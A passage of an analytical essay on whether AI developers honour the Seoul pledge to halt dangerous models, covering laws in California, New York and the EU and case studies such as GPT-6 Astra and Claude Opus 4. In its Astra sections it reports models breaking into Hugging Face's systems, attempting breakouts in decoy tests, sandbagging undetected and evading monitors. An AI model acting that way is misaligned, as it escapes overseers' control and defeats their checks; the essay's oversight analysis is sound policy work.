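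One defence of the change relies on the revision clause in the preamble, since Anthropic published its reasons. If the clause covers the halt pledge itself, Anthropic was free to replace the pledge, but so is every other signatory, and the pledge never committed them to much. If the clause does not cover the pledge, Anthropic is still bound by it, and its policy no longer provides for keeping it.

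Anthropic could also point to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers more risks, including cyberattacks. The transparency page describes that framework as a way to assess models and choose mitigations, and does not mention a duty to stop.

Version 3 allows Anthropic to break the Seoul pledge, but this does not mean that the company has broken it. In September, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The case is harder for models that cross the research threshold. For these models, the company recommends security roughly at RAND's Level 4 and strong arguments that even its own most privileged employees could not use them to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally. If Anthropic builds the models it told investors to expect and cannot meet the standards it considers necessary, the Seoul pledge would probably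 require it to halt. Version 3 would require a halt only if one of the first two scenarios in Appendix A applied.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

If the problem with stopping is that others continue, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. In the earlier example, if both developers slow down enough to each halve their risk to 1%, the combined risk falls from 3.96% to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. This is about the same as if one of them halted completely, and neither gains an advantage.

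Appendix A would not achieve this, even if every company adopted it. Each would have to match its rivals only if all of them could show that their models were safe. If none could, none would have to delay, and they could all release dangerous models without breaking their policies. In version 3, Anthropic therefore recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It prefers national regulation, with similar standards across countries, to voluntary schemes.

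Kaplan signed the July employees' statement on slowing the whole frontier five months after defending the end of Anthropic's pause commitment. The two positions are consistent, because in February he had objected to stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company heads who called for a slower pace in September also wanted an arrangement that covered their rivals.

Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since done more, though its critics have not always been satisfied. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He thought it was stronger in some ways than a similar proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

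In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The Seoul pledge relies entirely on developers' willingness.

One of the voluntary steps was to pause the general release of new advanced models while safety and security measures caught up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nothing in Appendix A clearly required the pause. If it lasts long enough and costs enough, Mowshowitz may have to make his public admission.

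## Who can enforce the pledge

No court could order a company to keep the halt pledge. The Seoul Commitments are not a treaty, because treaties are agreements between states. They are almost certainly not a contract either, since the governments gave the companies nothing in return and the text offers no remedy if a company breaks the pledge. No inspector monitors the companies, and a breach carries no penalty. A company that released a model it could not make safe would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps legal action under other laws.

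Companies' record on their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House suggests how well they keep such promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies, ten of which also signed the Seoul Commitments. They turned eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

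The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, so a zero does not prove that a company's security was bad. But outsiders cannot fully check the halt pledge without some evidence of security, because the pledge also covers the risk of theft. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about each promise, for instance six months after making it. The Seoul Commitments set no date for such a report.

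### The host governments

Britain and South Korea secured the commitments, but neither seems to have published an assessment of whether the companies kept them. British officials updated the list of signatories, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the companies' models. The institute relies on developers' cooperation, so it cannot require a test or block a release. Non-profits, not governments, tracked which companies had not published the safety frameworks they promised. British parliamentarians who accused Google DeepMind of a breach had to write to the company because no regulator was responsible for hearing the complaint.

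Naver and Samsung are based in South Korea, whose National AI Strategy Committee opposed slowing AI development in October 2026. The committee held a seminar on 1 October in response to calls from the heads of American companies for a slower pace. Park (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* that the committee wanted South Korea to build its own frontier models and become one of the world's top three AI powers, while its ability to test and control AI improved even faster.

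Seo (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위* that companies and experts at the seminar feared South Korea would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean AI company Upstage, said the country should first develop AI that can improve itself, and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with global trends. If such a model would exceed a company's threshold, the halt pledge requires the company to slow down and add safeguards first. Choi Dae-seon, a professor at Soongsil University, warned that existing Korean rules could not adequately manage frontier AI, whose abilities are becoming broader and less predictable.

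The committee's position is technically compatible with the pledge, because Naver could halt one dangerous model while the rest of the industry continued. But a government trying to catch up with the United States and China is unlikely to press Naver to stop.

### Three laws that take up parts of the promise

California, New York and the European Union have each put parts of the Seoul promises into law, but none has made the halt pledge itself a legal duty. The two American laws hold a company to its current framework. The European code of practice contains a rule against proceeding, but signing is voluntary, and signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

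| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework rules apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for the most advanced |
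| Must the company publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | Code signatories give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if necessary |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Must it stop at an unacceptable risk? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Code signatories must, judged by their own criteria |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
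| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds and mitigations, and how the company reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

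The law does not require a company's framework to include a stopping rule. If a company includes one and ignores it, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty, but a company without one could release the same model without breaking its framework. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. The revenue threshold probably also exempts small signatories such as Magic. IBM earns far more than $500 million, but its small models may need too little computing power to be covered.

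A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently remove a stopping rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish its explanation on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old published version still applied on 2 March. Even if a court agreed, the maximum penalty per violation is only $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and a smaller share for larger ones.

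Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains, in Anthropic's words, "our voluntary safety policy". Violating the voluntary policy would therefore probably not violate the legally enforceable framework. The Attorney General could argue that the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the voluntary policy also fits this definition.

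The law's ban on false statements could apply to the Seoul pledge more directly. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If a company claimed to be keeping the pledge while knowingly selling a model it could not make safe, the claim could violate the ban regardless of what was in the company's framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could avoid this kind of violation by not mentioning the pledge.

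SB 53 also partly fills the gap in reporting to governments. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries may reveal a dangerous model before its release, but developers do not have to announce that they have halted one.

### The ban that New York removed

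New York came closer to imposing a duty to stop when its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes committed by an AI acting on its own. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

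This ban was stricter than the halt pledge in one important respect, because a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, even if the company considered the model below its own threshold. The definition of deployment also covered the company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing and testing models. But the ban did not apply to development, so a company could have continued training a model it was not allowed to release.

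Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is vague, although courts use similar standards in negligence cases. The legislature could have defined the term more precisely, but the replacement text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* omits the ban on releases that pose such a risk. It also omits the power to seek an injunction against a dangerous release and defines deployment as giving other people access. The governor signed these amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

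Under New York's amended law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The law contains no similar ban for dangerous models. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and might demand more detailed frameworks, but it would probably struggle to justify a new duty to halt after the legislature removed the old ban.

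### The European rule against proceeding

The European code of practice is the closest legal counterpart to the halt pledge. Measure 4.2 (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) allows a company that signs the code to develop, sell or use a model only if the company has determined that the model's "systemic" (large-scale) risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The rule covers use as well as release, so it is clearer about internal deployment than the Seoul text.

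However, Measure 4.1 lets each company define acceptable risk, much as each Seoul signatory chooses its own threshold. The company must justify its criteria, include a safety margin and give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, an unredacted copy of its framework. Before selling a model, it must also explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. A company could set a lenient standard, but it would have to defend it to a regulator.

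The code also prohibits companies from retaliating against independent testers who follow certain rules. Companies normally may not delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. SaferAI had found no comparable promise in any of the twelve company frameworks it graded.

The code exempts a company from its security rules for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a model that is weaker overall could still be better at, say, designing pathogens.

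*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing the code is optional because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (reproduced in Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that broke Measure 4.2 would therefore not automatically have broken the law, but it would need another way to show that it had dealt with the risk.

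The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, have models withdrawn and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters and that it can be fined just for refusing a request for information. European officials could therefore remove a dangerous model from their own market, but they probably could not stop an American company from training one at home that it did not offer in Europe.

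They may also struggle to find out about such a model in time. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

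### Claims made to customers and investors

Consumer protection law offers another route in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

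The FTC could use this power to enforce the Seoul pledge only if a company made a misleading claim that mattered to customers. A broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. The case would be stronger if the company continued to advertise the promise after deciding not to keep it. Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its own commitment to pause, which makes deception harder to show. It still lists the Seoul Commitments among its voluntary commitments, though the loose wording gives it some protection.

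Securities law protects investors from false or misleading statements about facts that matter to a company's value. Anthropic declared in its November filing that its threshold for automated research had been met, so that statement carries legal risks that a blog post might not. A listed company might also have to disclose a long and expensive halt, even though the Seoul Commitments let it keep the halt private. But because investors usually want the company to make money, they are more likely to sue over a concealed halt than over a dangerous release, unless the release causes a disaster that hurts the share price.

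### Boards and staff

A company's board can enforce the pledge by ordering a halt or replacing a chief executive who refuses. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, has the power to appoint a majority of the board over time. This should make it easier for the board to accept lost revenue. However, the board also approves changes to Anthropic's safety policy, so it can relax a rule instead of enforcing it.

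An outside reviewer also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments, as Williams and Freund describe. The reviewer could find that the company had skipped a required approval, which is different from deciding that a model was too dangerous to release.

Employees may be the first to know that a company has ignored its own test results. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 protects some staff who report to the Attorney General or federal authorities. To qualify, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Reporting a breach of the Seoul pledge does not by itself qualify them for protection, but a release that seriously violated the pledge would often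 create such a danger.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who saw the test results might not be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and normally tell directors about reports every quarter. The amended New York law has no section on whistleblowers. The EU has set up a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers.

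Employees can alert someone with the power to act, but they cannot stop a release themselves. In California, their reports to the authorities are exempt from public records requests, so the public might not learn of the warning.

### The White House agreement of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, heads of American companies agreed with President Trump to establish voluntary safety standards. They promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026). They also promised to try to prevent their AI tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies had agreed to develop "robust internal controls".

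None of these reported terms requires a company to stop developing or deploying a model. The promise of auditors is firmer than the Seoul text, which leaves outside assessment optional. But the auditors' question is too narrow for the halt pledge, because a model can work as its designers intended and still help someone make a weapon, for example by accurately answering difficult biology questions. The reported terms also do not specify what happens if an auditor finds a problem.

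Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and said he was considering a board of ten people to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name any members. Such a board could provide the outside judgement that the Seoul Commitments lack if it had the power to block a release. The US government forced a withdrawal in June 2026 without such a board, by using export controls against two Anthropic models.

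## Models that reached a threshold and were released with safeguards

Since nobody can force a company to halt, the best evidence about the pledge is what companies did when their own models reached a threshold. A company has invoked the halt pledge if four things are true:

1. It had stated a threshold.
2. It found that a model had reached the threshold, or could not rule this out.
3. It judged that the mitigations available to it were insufficient.
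4. It stopped developing or deploying the model, and gave these as its reasons.

The test has to include cases where a company cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, because evaluations of dangerous capabilities seldom give a definite answer and a company could otherwise escape the pledge by staying unsure. A company's stated reasons for halting matter because companies also stop work on models for other reasons, such as high running costs, a security breach or a government order. The test will miss any halt that a company kept secret.

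Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that had reached, or might have reached, a stated threshold. The table covers the first such model from each company and the two that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks.

| Model | Released | Threshold | What the company found | Stop attributed to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons | Could not rule it out | None known |
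| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's High threshold in biology | Treated it as reached, as a precaution | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out in August; reached in September | Some work on Astra, temporarily |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | The same | Reached | None known |

Releasing these models did not in itself break the pledge, because paragraph IV lets a company proceed if its safeguards keep the risk below the threshold. The pledge works as intended when a company writes a standard for its safeguards before a model needs them, then meets that standard before release. A company avoids the pledge if it releases the model after lowering the standard at the last minute, or without ever having written one.

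### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first switched on its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, because of the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, the model did better than its predecessors in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

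Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. It therefore described the protections as "precautionary and provisional" and kept the option of returning to level 2 if further tests were reassuring. It did rule out that the model needed level 4.

Anthropic added to its filters against misuse by improving its detection of jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and by paying outsiders who found new ones. It also tightened security around the model's weights to guard against theft.

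The dispute is about the security standard, whose requirements for protecting against sophisticated insiders Anthropic had relaxed eight days before releasing Opus 4. If Anthropic's security already met the stricter standard, the change did not affect the release. If it did not, the old policy would have required Anthropic to hold Opus 4 back until its security met that standard, and the company avoided a delay by changing the rule. Outsiders could not easily tell which was true, because companies keep the details of their security private.

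The timing looks bad, but it could be innocent, because a company is most likely to find faults in a standard's wording when it first has to apply it. Anthropic's argument for the change was also reasonable. Still, Anthropic could have shown good faith by stating whether its systems met the old version.

Obsolete objected to a different change, Anthropic's dropping of a promise it made in 2023. Anthropic had said that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4, including the tests that would warn of its approach. The policy in force in May 2025 had capability thresholds for level 4 but no warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had mentioned the dropped promise in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the main list of changes on its website.

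The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at will, because the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure is real but internal. The missing tests probably did not affect the decision on Opus 4, since they concerned the next level up. They would have made it easier to tell when models were nearing that level, which Anthropic found seriously difficult within a year.

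With Opus 4, the pledge worked as intended for the risk of misuse, because Anthropic had a threshold, took an uncertain result seriously and had new safeguards running on the day of release. Whether it also did so for the risk of theft depends on whether Anthropic could have met the standard it had just relaxed.

### OpenAI's first High model in biology

ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to act as if it could.

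Under the framework OpenAI had published three months earlier, the company starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding. OpenAI later recalled that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it had described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and consulting outside experts.

OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and a score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached the threshold. It can then run slower studies, such as laboratory trials or expert assessments. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best tools available. Because users may later find ways to get more out of the model, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, which makes it reasonable to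 treat a borderline model as High.

Under the framework, OpenAI can argue in three ways that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a High model:

- They cannot get dangerous help out of it, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring catches them before they have done too much damage.
- Only people OpenAI has reason to trust can use it.

For ChatGPT agent, which was sold to the public, OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on automated monitors that checked conversations about biology.

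The framework also requires OpenAI to list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each one, and decide how to measure the safeguards and how well they must perform. But OpenAI sets the required performance separately for each release, and the framework's list of safeguards is only illustrative. Someone who read the framework in April could not have worked out how many failures would block a release in July.

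This is still the clearest case of the pledge working as intended. OpenAI wrote the threshold and the outline of the standard before the model needed them, and I have found no sign that it weakened either. It was also an easy case, because the evidence of danger was thin, the safeguards did not prevent a wide release, and OpenAI gave up little by being careful.

OpenAI's precautionary use of biology safeguards looks better in hindsight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures that scientists had written from their own experience. Astra scored 48%, compared with 36% for the 80th percentile of a group of twelve experts with PhDs. Astra also achieved the highest scores that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had recorded on two of its own tests. OpenAI had been running biology safeguards for more than a year by the time a model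 was this capable. It took the same approach in cybersecurity, where it released its first model treated as High in February 2026.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical

Astra was a harder case, because at the Critical level OpenAI's framework restricts development as well as release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
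| 18 August | Said that many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this score because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and completed the attack using a different one it had memorized.

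OpenAI therefore built a second test from twenty serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new weaknesses in both and turned them into working attacks. This is close to what the threshold describes, so the finding seems well supported. It is also more credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid it.

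OpenAI also had to consider the Critical threshold in biology, where the framework contains the same instruction to halt. The company had Astra predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished.

| What the model had to predict | OpenAI's provisional warning level | Astra's best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
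| Which mammals' cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How bacterial viruses and their hosts evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra was below the warning level on all four, but the levels are tentative. OpenAI set three of them after internal discussions and a survey of fourteen outside experts, and expects to change them. It also retired an older test after finding that a label in the test environment revealed how many answers were correct. Astra had scored 0% on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, which is odd because Astra is the stronger model. The question of halting doesn't arise when a model is found to be below a threshold, so that finding deserves as much scrutiny as a finding that it is above.

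### The rule that OpenAI was supposed to follow

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which it had not done in April 2025. The framework has an appendix on safeguards at the High level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the response to Critical capabilities was still missing.

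OpenAI had planned to update its safety rules before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the update was still under way on 18 August, and OpenAI seems not to have published a new version before it released Astra. The system card of 3 September repeats the April 2025 definition of Critical almost unchanged.

The requirements that OpenAI described in August come closest to a Critical standard. They included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If these count, OpenAI specified most of the standard on the same day that it announced the problem, and the instruction to halt applied only briefly. If they do not, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra, but it acknowledged on 18 August that some training and evaluations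 were going ahead because they met the new requirements.

The framework calls for additional safeguards during development even before a model is formally classified as Critical, if OpenAI forecasts that it will reach that level. OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, when the requirements were in place, but from 7 August it acted as though Astra might already have reached that level.

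OpenAI did not mention the instruction to halt in any of its three announcements about Astra. On 1 September it justified the release with a different part of the framework, arguing that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That is a fair test for a release, but it does not explain why development could continue in the weeks before.

### Which of the pauses count

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened, and used the pause to improve its monitoring and isolate its test environments. OpenAI was responding to an accident, not invoking the pledge, even though the accident exposed the kind of danger the threshold was meant to catch.

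The pause that OpenAI announced on 7 August is different because OpenAI had a stated threshold, could not rule out that Astra had reached it, judged that the controls on some of its work were too weak, and stopped that work for this reason. These four conditions hold for the paused activities but not for Astra as a whole, which stayed in development throughout. OpenAI applied its own rule only in part, but the pause was useful because work could resume only after it met the new requirements.

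The delay to the largest training run is harder to classify. OpenAI attributed the delay to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, and the run was for future versions of the model. OpenAI held the run back until it had set stricter requirements for the safety and security of the training environment, then restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

### Astra's safeguards

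OpenAI had to protect against people using Astra to attack others and against Astra attacking someone without being asked. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably, added filters, and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to add more cybersecurity defenders.

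On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, so much depends on the other layers of safeguards. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%. If the filters then caught 95% of the attempts that got through, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would fall to about 4%. The true figure could be lower or higher, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who keep trying.

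For the second danger, OpenAI relied on training Astra to respect limits and on monitoring what it did. In decoy tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. It also told readers to consider evidence that Astra can recognise when it is being tested.

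OpenAI's automated monitoring systems check the model's actions and written reasoning, and alert staff to likely violations of important security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. That is a lot of computing power to devote to safety, and it is evidence that the threshold changed what the company did.

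But Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told it to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

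OpenAI's framework also covers this problem. It requires the case for releasing a High or Critical model to hold up even if the model can undermine its safeguards. OpenAI partly addresses this with some monitors that inspect the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Still, the case for releasing Astra depends heavily on the model having no tendency to evade its monitors, which is harder to verify than its ability to do so.

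OpenAI mostly followed the intended order with Astra by finding the danger, adding safeguards, and then releasing the model. It delayed the work, restricted access and paid for extensive monitoring. But it wrote the standard after it already had the model, so on 7 August nobody outside the company could have said what result would have prevented Astra's release. Astra is therefore a weaker example of the pledge working than ChatGPT agent, although the danger was much greater.

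### What the British test adds

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test on a simulated company network. The institute had secured the network and had not deliberately left a way in, unlike in its earlier tests. Both Astra models broke in without human help on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

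*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A customer using the public version against a well-defended company would have a much harder time.

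The institute considered its results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is valuable because companies usually judge their own models, and here a government body ran its own test. But the halt pledge depends on the residual risk *R*, which a test without safeguards cannot measure. Although the institute confirmed that Astra needs strong safeguards, the public still has to rely mainly on OpenAI to judge whether the company's safeguards are strong enough.

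OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical before launching it in November. In one respect, this release fit the purpose of the pledge better than GPT-6 Astra's did, because OpenAI had set its stricter requirements in August, before this model needed them.

The new model is also considerably more dangerous if misused. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts, and safeguards that were just sufficient in September might no longer be sufficient in November. The rating does not reflect this because Critical is OpenAI's highest level. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when an existing safeguards report no longer covers a model's risks, but there is no higher threshold to trigger one, so OpenAI has to notice the problem itself.

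## Models withheld, delayed or withdrawn

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and stopped its training runs again in September. Anthropic, also a signatory, kept one model from the public and postponed the training of another, and the US government took two Anthropic models off the market. Each case has to meet the same four conditions to count as an invocation of the halt pledge: the company had stated a threshold, the model had or might have reached it, the company judged its safeguards insufficient, and it stopped and explained the stop in those terms.

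### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations. The first were the partners in Project Glasswing, who used it for defensive security work. Anthropic then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses.

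The likely reasoning is that attackers could use the same model to find the same flaws, so giving defenders access first gives them time to fix those flaws.

No threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required this restriction, because the policy had none for cyberattacks. The company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework does assess cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers, so a tier could have contributed to the decision. But Anthropic mentions no tier in its account of the programme, so the decision was probably discretionary. It may well have been right, but outsiders could not tell what would have to change before Anthropic sold a model with the same abilities to everyone.

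The restriction was not a halt in the pledge's sense either, because giving a model only to vetted partners still deploys it. Restricted access is one of the mitigations that can keep the residual risk below a threshold, and the pledge not to deploy "at all" applies only if even a restricted release would be too dangerous.

Five months later, OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which suggests that a restricted release costs a company much less than withholding a model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also block some legitimate security work, so the restriction still has a downside for the public.

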